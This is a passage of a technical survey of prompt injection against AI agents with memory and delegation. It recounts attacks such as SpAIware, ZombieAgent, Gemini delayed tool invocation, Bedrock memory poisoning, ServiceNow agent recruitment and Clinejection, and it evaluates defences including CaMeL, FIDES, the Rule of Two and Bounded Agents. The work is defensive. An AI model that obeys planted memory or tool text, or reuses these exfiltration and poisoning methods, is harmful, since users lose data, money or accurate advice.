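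Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that a group of well-protected agents can still be unsafe. They used CaMeL, which splits an agent into two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request without seeing untrusted data, and the other processes that data without access to tools, so outside text can't add a tool call to the agent's plan.

The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so it treated the request as trusted and added an email to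 an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

They also prove that such a path exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, if the agents can put tool results into requests to each other. To prevent this, they send instructions and data separately, so that the planning model sees only the instructions. Ordinary code keeps tool results out of the instructions, much as a parameterised query keeps data separate from the command.

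Boundary laundering was rare in the benchmark. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% with separate channels. Every successful attack in the 0.2% involved boundary laundering and targeted GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older models. Attackers who knew about the weakness might succeed more often.

On a set of industrial tasks, protecting the individual agents lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

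These figures don't show whether splitting the work improved security, because Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the single-agent and multi-agent versions only on usefulness, where the two scored about the same (71.0% and 71.7%).

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compared an orchestrator that read a set of documents itself with one that delegated the reading to a weaker subagent. The pairs were Claude Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra in Codex. When the orchestrator delegated the reading, the weakest agent determined the whole system's error rate across 180 facts. The agents resisted explicit injected instructions throughout, so the danger was that content would mislead them. The experiment covered only one kind of document, with one run per task. Still, it shows that giving the reading to a cheaper model,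 a common way to save money, can make the whole system less accurate.

Splitting work therefore improves safety only under certain conditions. The agent that reads outside text should have no dangerous tools, and the agent that acts should receive the result as data, with its origin attached and its permissions limited by ordinary code. The six-step path meets none of these conditions, because the orchestrator that reads the email also writes the finance subagent's instructions. Attaching the origin also has a drawback, since restrictive labels can then spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, because agents that each pass their own tests may still fail together.

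Some products now check hand-overs between agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses one classifier when an agent delegates a task and another when the subagent returns its result. The first can block the task. According to InfoQ (2026), the second examines the subagent's full history, so it can detect a hostile page that the final summary doesn't mention. However, it can only add a warning, which the orchestrator may ignore. In Kwon's experiment, models often granted access despite an "unverified" tag.

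## Cases reported in products

Most of the experiments so far used agents that researchers set up for testing, but multi-step and delayed injection paths also exist in products that people use every day. Security researchers found most of these paths and reported them to the vendors, but in two cases outsiders actually used them.

| Product | Source | Store or intermediary | Dangerous action | Demonstration or real use |
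|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (SpAIware) | Web page or document | Long-term memory | Loading an image from an outsider's server | Demonstration |
| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | Email, file or ticket | Long-term memory | Sending data out | Demonstration |
| Gemini | Uploaded document | The conversation | Saving false memories | Demonstration |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Web page | Session summary in memory | Requesting a web address that carries data | Demonstration |
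| ElizaOS | Another user's message | Shared long-term memory | Transferring cryptocurrency | Demonstration |
| Several AI assistants | Link on a web page or in an email | Long-term memory | Recommending a company | Real attempts |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Support ticket | A second agent | Changing records, sending mail | Demonstration |
| ChatGPT apps | A connected app | The shared conversation | Calling another app's tools | Demonstration |
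| Cline | Title of a public bug report | An agent and a build cache | Publishing software | Real misuse, entry point unproven |

### Planted memories in ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed SpAIware, an attack that used ChatGPT's long-term memory, in September 2024. OpenAI had introduced the feature that May, and according to *Trust No AI* (2024), websites, documents and images could all cause ChatGPT to write to it. Rehberger used this to save an instruction that applied to every later conversation. The instruction made ChatGPT include an invisible image in its answers, with the conversation in the image's web address, so loading the image sent the text to an outside server.

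OpenAI added a check for unsafe image addresses to the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger's own account on Embrace The Red, explains that the check ran on the user's device, so each version of ChatGPT needed it separately. The iPhone app lacked it, and OpenAI later released the Mac and Android apps without it too.

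Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June Rehberger demonstrated the full attack, including the theft of conversations, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app. The fix removed the last edge in the flow graph by stopping images from carrying messages to an outside server, but websites and documents could still write to memory. This protects the user's secrets, but an outsider can still mislead the user by planting false memories.

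Rehberger also showed that a planted memory can let an attacker control ChatGPT remotely. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory made ChatGPT fetch further instructions from a public web page. The attacker could edit that page at any time, and so could choose new instructions long after planting the memory. Someone who inspected the memory would have found only a pointer to the page.

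Rehberger and Manuel Herrador have since written an academic paper on SpAIware, which *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of defences, uses the attack as a worked example. In its model, loading the memory counts as reading untrusted text, so a rule that treated every new conversation as clean would miss SpAIware.

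A year after the fix, outsiders could still write to ChatGPT's memory. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, explains that users could by then connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. These connections gave outsiders many more ways to reach the same memory that SpAIware had used. Radware found that hostile text in these services could plant rules in long-term memory that took effect each time someone used the agent. The text could be in an email's footer or in white letters on a white background. SecurityWeek reports that Radware told OpenAI in September 2025 and that OpenAI released a fix on 16 December.

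### A one-turn delay in Gemini

Google had a defence against the first step of SpAIware. Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this with a document that took effect one turn later. Hidden text in the document put a conditional request into Gemini's summary. When the user next gave an ordinary reply, Gemini treated the request as the user's own and saved several false personal details. It repeated one of them when Rehberger later asked about it.

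The defence failed because it depended on what Gemini was processing at that moment. By the next turn, Gemini was answering the user, but the hostile text was still in the conversation. Rehberger recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and had announced no fix when Rehberger published. Rehberger had reported the underlying technique more than a year earlier. According to Techzine, Google responded to an earlier data theft by restricting how Gemini displays links, but took no further steps against delayed tool use itself. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware similarly blocked a way to send data out.

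Google's rating has some justification, because the user has to open a hostile document and keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. However, Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) presents a study that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, including permanent memory poisoning, using emails and calendar invitations as well as shared documents.

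### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents. If a developer turns on its memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. This placement gives the summary a lot of authority, even though it can include text from any web page the agent has read. The service can keep summaries for up to a year.

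Royce Lu and Jay Chen tested whether a web page could plant instructions in an assistant's memory in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They built a travel assistant that used Amazon's default summarising instructions. When a user gave it a link to a hostile page, its answer looked normal because the page's hidden text targeted the summarising step. That step copied the hidden instruction into the summary saved to memory. In later sessions, the assistant used its web-reading tool to send the user's conversation history to an outside server without telling the user.

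Both this attack and SpAIware sent data out through an operation that looks like reading. Fetching a page or an image also sends its address to a server, and the address can contain data. An engineer who listed only mail and payments as dangerous actions would miss both attacks.

Amazon changed nothing, and Unit 42 agrees that this is not a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon says developers can easily prevent such attacks by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, its optional filters, with the policy against prompt attacks. Lu and Chen's demonstration shows what can happen with memory on and Guardrails off, but it doesn't test Amazon's claim.

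### Agents that handle money

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and chat with people on platforms such as Discord. Agents built with it manage more than $25 million. Researchers at Princeton University found that one user could plant a false rule in an agent's long-term memory, causing the agent to send a different user's money to the wrong address. The agent used the same memory across platforms, so a message on Discord could affect a request made elsewhere. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes the research for a general audience.

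The $25 million is the amount such agents managed, and none of it is known to have been stolen this way. To measure the risk, the researchers built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attack cases and ran it on four models. Even the strongest models followed planted memories more than half the time. Marking outside text with special tags worked well against ordinary injections but did nothing against planted memories.

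Asking the user for confirmation didn't help much either, because the agent filled in the outsider's address as the default before asking. In the invoice example, too, a user confirming the October email would have to notice the second recipient to catch the attack. Additional security training reduced the attack success rate to about 2%, but only on simpler tasks. The researchers advise that an agent should never transfer money based on memory alone.

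### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of outsiders trying to plant memories in real assistants comes from advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts ask for a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor.

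Each victim has to click a link, as in first-order cross-site scripting (XSS). But the effect can last, as in stored XSS, because the assistant may save the claim and favour the company weeks later.

The link also makes the text harder to recognise as an outsider's, because it puts the text where the user types. In Piet and colleagues' tests, a rule that let an assistant save only the user's own messages worked well. That rule would not block this prompt unless the software recorded that the text came from a link.

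Microsoft counted attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the claim or how many recommendations changed. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce the behaviour described in several earlier reports about its own Copilot. Copilot's protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories.

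How hostile these companies were is also debatable. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, that are marketed as improving visibility in AI answers. CiteMET's maker told de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. Still, a visitor who clicks a summary button hasn't agreed to a lasting change in their assistant. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust the site's comment section, where anyone can write.

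### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

Stored text can also reach a sink through another agent. ServiceNow sells software for support tickets and other office work, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide up a task. In a test, Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, put hostile text into a ticket using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed records out.

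Now Assist agents normally act with the privileges of whoever started the task. They therefore followed the outsider's text with the administrator's access, an example of the confused deputy problem. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents that a company publishes in the same place join the same team and can find each other. An agent that sorts tickets can therefore call on one that edits them, even if no administrator decided to allow it.

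Costello recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person's approval before any agent edits records or sends mail. The attack works only if the powerful tools run without such approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but both recommendations can be followed without buying it.

### Apps that share a ChatGPT conversation

ChatGPT apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, let other companies' software run inside a chat. Their number grew from 122 that December to 888 by May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share its context. This lets a user find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another, but it also lets one app's text influence what ChatGPT does with the next.

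Wang, Jha and Lin built a malicious app to demonstrate the problem (*Confused ChatGPT*, 2026). In one attack, the app added text to the conversation, and when the user later searched for a hotel through a legitimate app, ChatGPT searched in the wrong city. In another, ChatGPT called the legitimate app's tools without any request from the user. The researchers confirmed that both kinds of attack worked on six ChatGPT models.

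They also found two undocumented options that made the attack stronger. One gave an app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hid the message from the user. OpenAI reviews apps before publication, but some apps compose their messages while running, often from material on their own servers, so a reviewer can't know in advance what they will send.

Wang and colleagues reported this to OpenAI, and the two options still worked when they wrote the paper. They propose removing the options and marking each message with the app it came from, but regard this as a stopgap because apps would still share one context. Banning such messages would break many legitimate apps, such as a language course that asks ChatGPT to write a review exercise after each quiz. The attacks last only as long as the conversation, and Wang and colleagues leave planting longer-lasting memories to future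 work.

### The Cline release

The most serious case affected Cline, an open-source programming agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to answer issues, which are bug reports and requests posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) showed that an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's program. The agent had no access to the keys for publishing Cline, but it could write to a cache of files that other automated jobs reuse to save time. The job that published Cline's nightly test version used this cache, and its publishing keys also worked for ordinary releases. A hostile title could therefore lead to a hostile version of Cline, although only the first step involved a language model. Monitoring the agent's memory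 and messages would not have covered the cache.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting a substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and replaced its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February somebody used the old key, which still worked, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent program from the memory experiments.

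Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew support for that version. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Cline says its extensions for code editors were never affected. However, the intruder could have used the same key to publish something much more harmful.

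The intruder probably got the key through prompt injection, but nobody has proved it. Khan had tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository. In Cline's public logs, Khan found that the nightly job had failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways that looked like the effects of a poisoned cache. The issue-answering agent was the most obvious way to poison the cache, but Khan could not tell whether the intruder had used it. The failures came before Khan's article, so someone else had apparently found a way in independently.

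### What case reports can establish

One successful demonstration proves that a path exists, at least in the version and with the settings the researcher used. It can also show that a vendor's fix was incomplete, as ZombieAgent did for ChatGPT's memory. This is often all an engineer drawing a flow graph needs to know.

Case reports can't show how common such attacks are. Researchers publish the attacks that work, often using settings they chose, and many of them work for companies that sell protection. Larger collections have the same limit. The thirty-six prominent studies that Brodt and colleagues analyse are not a random sample of what happens to users. Microsoft's count comes closest to measuring real activity, but it covers only the first step. Estimating the harm would also require the rates at which assistants saved, retrieved and acted on the planted claims.

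The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because misuse is easy to miss. The image in SpAIware was invisible, and a user who gets a biased recommendation has no reason to suspect a button they clicked last month. People noticed the Cline release because it was public. Researchers who find a problem may also struggle to report it. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records a day of messages with OpenAI in December 2024 about where Tenable should send its findings. Vendors are in the best position to measure the problem, since they could count how often an assistant writes to memory just after reading an outsider's text.

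## Rules over the flow graph

A flow rule allows or blocks an action based on the paths or labels that lead to it. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so it can work even when hostile text has fooled the model. A filter, by contrast, classifies text, and a warning in the prompt relies on the model to follow it.

The basic rule is that every path in the flow graph from an untrusted source (a node in $U$) to a dangerous action (a node in $D$) must pass through an approved check (a node in $C$). An engineer can test this by deleting the nodes in $C$ and checking that no node in $D$ is still reachable from $U$.

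The invoice example has no checks, and the email can reach the mail tool along two paths. One goes straight through Session 1 (edges 1 and 7), and the other through memory and Session 2 (edges 1, 2, 3 and 6). A check on what enters memory would cut only the path through memory, while a check just before the mail tool would cut both.

"Approved" means that the system's owner decided beforehand to rely on the check. The check could be a person who confirms the action, or code that compares a recipient with the firm's customer list. What the check approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses an email assistant whose user, Alice, approves each reply. If her approval only unlocks the mail tool for one message, an injected call can use the approval first to send private data, and the monitor then refuses Alice's own reply. Approving the exact message prevents this,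 because only that message can go out.

A graph drawn at design time includes edges that the agent may never use, such as edge 7. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead build a graph while the agent runs. In their system, FORGE, the nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge means that a later event may depend on an earlier one. They write policies in Datalog, a query language that handles chains of any length. In that notation, the basic rule takes three lines:

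```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d), not Checked(e).
Deny(a)    :- DangerousAction(a), Tainted(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event and is not the output of an approved check. FORGE evaluates such rules just before each tool call. Its own main example is a narrower rule that blocks an external message only if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

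### Labels and the join

A system doesn't need to search the whole history for paths if each piece of data carries a label summarizing where it came from. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics for this in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

The labels form a lattice, which is a set with an order and a way to combine any two members. Writing $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ means that $\ell_2$ is at least as strict as $\ell_1$. The join $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$ is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For trust there are two labels, with trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. Secrecy works the same way, with public $\sqsubseteq$ secret. A label can cover both:

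$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret}).$$

If an agent writes a note after reading a confidential invoice and a stranger's email, the note is therefore both untrusted and secret.

Labels can also name people. Suppose Ann, Ben and a customer may read one document, and Ann, Ben and an accountant may read another. Only Ann and Ben may read a text that draws on both, because the join keeps only the people on both lists. When labels list possible authors, the join merges the lists, since anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the combined text.

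Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built these labels into an agent program called FIDES. Since nobody can say which part of a context influenced a model's output, the output gets the join of everything the model read. When the agent calls a tool $f$, the result gets the label

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell_i \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, the $\ell_i$ are the labels of its arguments, and $\tau(x)$ is the label of each stored item $x$ that the tool reads. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label. In the formal model, labels therefore survive storage, which is necessary for defending against delayed injection.

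FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential tool call may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers:** data may go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

The reader policy limits who can receive what data, but it doesn't stop an injection from triggering a message. Developers can also relax the trusted-action policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the body.

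### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Labels alone make an agent nearly useless for some jobs, because a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every consequential action after it. FIDES avoids this by hiding any tool result whose label is stricter than the context's. It stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

Suppose the user wants three emails summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls the mail tool and gets back a variable. It passes the variable to a second, isolated model with no tools and gets the summary back in another variable. The planning model then sends that variable to the colleague. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without reading the emails. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty.

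Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether anyone did. It can query the isolated model and receive only a yes or no. FIDES can include the data's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. This is a form of declassification, the deliberate removal or lowering of a label after a check. A yes or no can hardly carry an injected instruction, but the outsider may still control which answer comes back.

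Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, each combined with planted injections. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and left out the yes-or-no restriction because few tasks needed it. The table shows how many injections succeeded, excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

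| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies provide the security but reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, and hiding text recovers some of that loss. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with policies completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies. The difference rose to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the variables better.

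The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could come from a source they had overlooked. This fairly tests enforcement, but it doesn't show whether a developer who didn't know the attacks in advance would label the right fields. Their formal guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

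Newer systems have somewhat improved the balance between security and task completion. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues combined FORGE with prompts that repeat the user's request. Attack success fell from 14.1% with the repeated request alone to 0.9% with FORGE added, about the same as with a conventional information-flow policy. Without an attack, agents completed 83.7% of tasks with the repeated request alone, 62.5% with FORGE added, and 33.2% with the conventional policy.

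Labels also work against people who ask an agent for someone else's private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. Across eight attacks, the system let through between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. One step still relies on a language model, which compares the outgoing text with the protected records. That model doesn't see the conversation, so the person asking has less chance to influence it. The paper's threat model excludes prompt injection, so these figures don't show how well the labels would stop a planted memory.

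### Fixing the plan first

A label-based agent can choose each step as it goes, and the system then checks that step against the policy. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted.

CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. For the Monday task in the invoice example, the program would fetch the inbox, pass the messages to a quarantined model for a summary, and show the result to the user. An interpreter written in ordinary code then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model has no tools and returns only values of a type fixed in advance, so an email can change the summary but not the program.

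Outside text can still influence the values the program passes to tools. If the program sends something the quarantined model wrote, an email that model read might influence the content or even the recipient. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value and checks the tags against a policy before every call. Because CaMeL also fixes the plan, outside text can't choose the tools, and the tags only have to cover the values passed to them.

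*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* judges such designs by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, some input to the imaginary agent would also let the attacker tell them apart. For example, if an assistant sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing extra, but one that makes it include a password reset code causes a leak.

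The main theorem concerns a "fence", which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is secure under this definition for every possible plan if the fence covers every tool that an injection could call and the system never gives those tools back. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call and that the model doesn't use secrets to decide when to obey. If the plan withdraws the mail tool even one step after the agent reads a hostile email, an injected message can go out in between.

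The same study models CaMeL-style agents, with mixed results:

- Without tags, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends to an outsider.
- With tags and a monitor that refuses to send private values, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But the monitor refuses the honest reply as well.
- If the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, each message passes the tag check because it is a harmless constant. The choice between them can still reveal something about the notes.

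CaMeL has a stricter mode that also tags a value with the conditions that led to it. This should close the last gap, but the study doesn't model that mode. The machine-checked proofs cover only leaks, not an injection that makes the agent delete a file without revealing anything.

Experiments on CaMeL give limited evidence of how well it works, because current models already resist many standard attacks. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, but most of those attacks also failed without it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with ELBA, a system in which a subagent keeps its tools after reading untrusted data and labels restrict what it may do with them. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, every model tested resisted all 105 attacks with either system, even with the policies switched off, so those attacks can no longer show which defence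 is better.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Tracking data through an agent takes a lot of engineering. A cheaper approach is to forbid combinations of abilities that an attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that an agent may have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- [A] it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- [B] it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
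- [C] it can "change state or communicate externally"

The rule builds on what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" and on a similar policy for the Chromium browser. A mail assistant normally has all three properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only messages from trustworthy senders, B by keeping it away from private data, or C by limiting new messages to trusted recipients or having a person approve each draft. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

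An agent may change its combination partway through. For example, it could browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hostile page may still be in its context at that point, but the agent can't send anything out.

The Rule of Two is stricter than the basic rule because it can forbid an agent that has all three abilities even if no path connects them. It is also looser because it lets an agent without access to private data read hostile pages and contact strangers, so an outsider could still use the agent to send spam. Meta says the rule targets only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Meta published the rule as design advice, without test results, and warns that people may approve a request without reading it.

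### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) develops forbidden combinations into a full authorisation system called the Agentic Principal Chain. The chain runs from the user through the orchestrator and its subagents to the tools. A gateway outside the model records each agent's permissions and what has already happened in the session.

Each agent has a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$. It lists the permitted resources $R$, action types $A$ and classes of data $D$, together with the forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When an agent passes on work, the gateway combines its scope with that of the next agent's role:

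$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

Action types and classes of data follow the same rule as resources, so permissions can only shrink along the chain, while prohibitions add up. The gateway allows an action only if it meets six conditions:

1. **Identity:** the agent making the request has a verifiable identity in the chain.
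2. **Scope:** the action is within the agent's permissions and remaining budget, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action and its parameters.
5. **Evidence:** the gateway can write the action to a tamper-evident log.
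6. **Intent:** the action fits a description of the task that the person starting the session fixed in advance.

Muruaga proves two structural results. "Blast radius monotonicity" concerns how much damage a compromised agent can do. Each resource has a damage value, and an agent can reach only the resources in its scope that fit its remaining damage budget. If $BR(p_i)$ is that set for the agent at position $i$ in the chain, then

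$$BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1}).$$

A subagent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it. The proof requires each subagent to inherit the budget already spent. The theorem guarantees that the reachable damage doesn't grow at any step, but not that it gets smaller.

"Composition soundness" concerns the forbidden combinations. Suppose every outcome the owner wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, such as reading a private file and sending external mail. If $X$ contains such a pair for each outcome, no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of them, because when the agent requests the later action of a pair, the earlier one is already in the session's history and the gateway refuses. This works only if the gateway handles requests one at a time and the list stays fixed during the session. Muruaga also allows longer forbidden sequences, for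 attacks that insert an extra step between the two actions.

The user may want a forbidden pair of actions, though. If the declared intent authorises both actions, it can lift the ban on that pair, and the theorem then covers only the pairs that are still forbidden.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of tool-using agents, Muruaga assumed that the model had already followed the injected instructions and tested whether the gateway would block the resulting call, so the results don't depend on how well a model resists injection. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of 510 directly harmful actions, because they needed only one permitted action. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. On the same cases, a simplified label-based rule performed similarly to the full list, letting through 1.7% of the thefts and 59.2% of the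 directly harmful actions.

On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one:

| Attack | No defence | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used a type of action that the user's task also required, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list.

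The gateway lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points when it refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. It blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed against the system. The one it didn't block split reading and sending across two sessions. The gateway's history covers only one session, so a delayed attack can continue in the next session, where the gateway has no record of the earlier steps.

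### The invoice example under each rule

In October, each defence depends on whether the memory record still has a label showing that its content came from an outsider. The outcomes in this table follow from the designs and are not test results.

| Defence | Record without a label | Record with a label |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, trusted-action policy | Both recipients get the invoice | Only the customer gets it |
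| CaMeL | Both recipients get the invoice | Only the customer gets it |
| Rule of Two | Both recipients get the invoice | A person must approve the email |
| Bounded Agents | Both recipients get the invoice, unless another condition catches it | The gateway blocks the email, if it treats the record as untrusted input |

Without a label, the false preference looks like the user's own. FIDES puts it in a trusted context, and CaMeL's planning model reads it along with the request. That model then writes a plan with two recipients. The outsider has influenced this plan even though it was fixed, as intended, before the model read anything marked as untrusted.

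If the record is labeled untrusted, FIDES hides it in a variable and CaMeL keeps it away from the planning model. Both can then plan from the user's request, which mentions only the customer. This result depends on the agent not using the record. If FIDES's planning model opens the variable, the context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the customer's copy too. If CaMeL's plan uses the quarantined model to find extra recipients, the outsider's address comes back tagged as untrusted, and the policy must reject it.

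FIDES's reader policy can catch the attack even if the memory record has no label, because the invoice has one. If that label permits only the firm and the customer to read the invoice, the outsider's address fails the check, provided someone has listed the right customer. An engineer who wants to protect against false memories may therefore want to label the valuable data first, especially if it is already in an orderly accounts folder.

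The Rule of Two counts abilities within a session, and a fresh context starts a new session. Without a label on the memory, Session 2 has private data and a mail tool but apparently no untrusted input, so it is within the limit. A labelled memory would count as untrusted input and bring the total to three, so the user would have to approve the email.

With Bounded Agents, the ban on sending external mail after reading accounts doesn't help, because the user's task requires both actions and the declared intent lifts the ban. The approval condition might catch the second recipient if the email counts as high-impact. The intent condition might also catch it if the task description names the customer's address, but Muruaga leaves detailed parameter checks to other tools. The gateway also tracks actions, not data labels. To use a saved label, it would have to treat retrieving an outsider's record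 as a separate type of action and forbid external mail after it.

All four approaches could instead stop the attack on the Monday, because saving a preference is a consequential action and a change of state, and is not part of a plan or declared intent to summarise the inbox. But this works only if saving to memory requires permission. In the invoice example, the update step runs by itself after the session, when the planner and gateway may have finished. If the enforcement code does cover that step, the cautious label applies to everything the step writes that day, including the user's real preferences.

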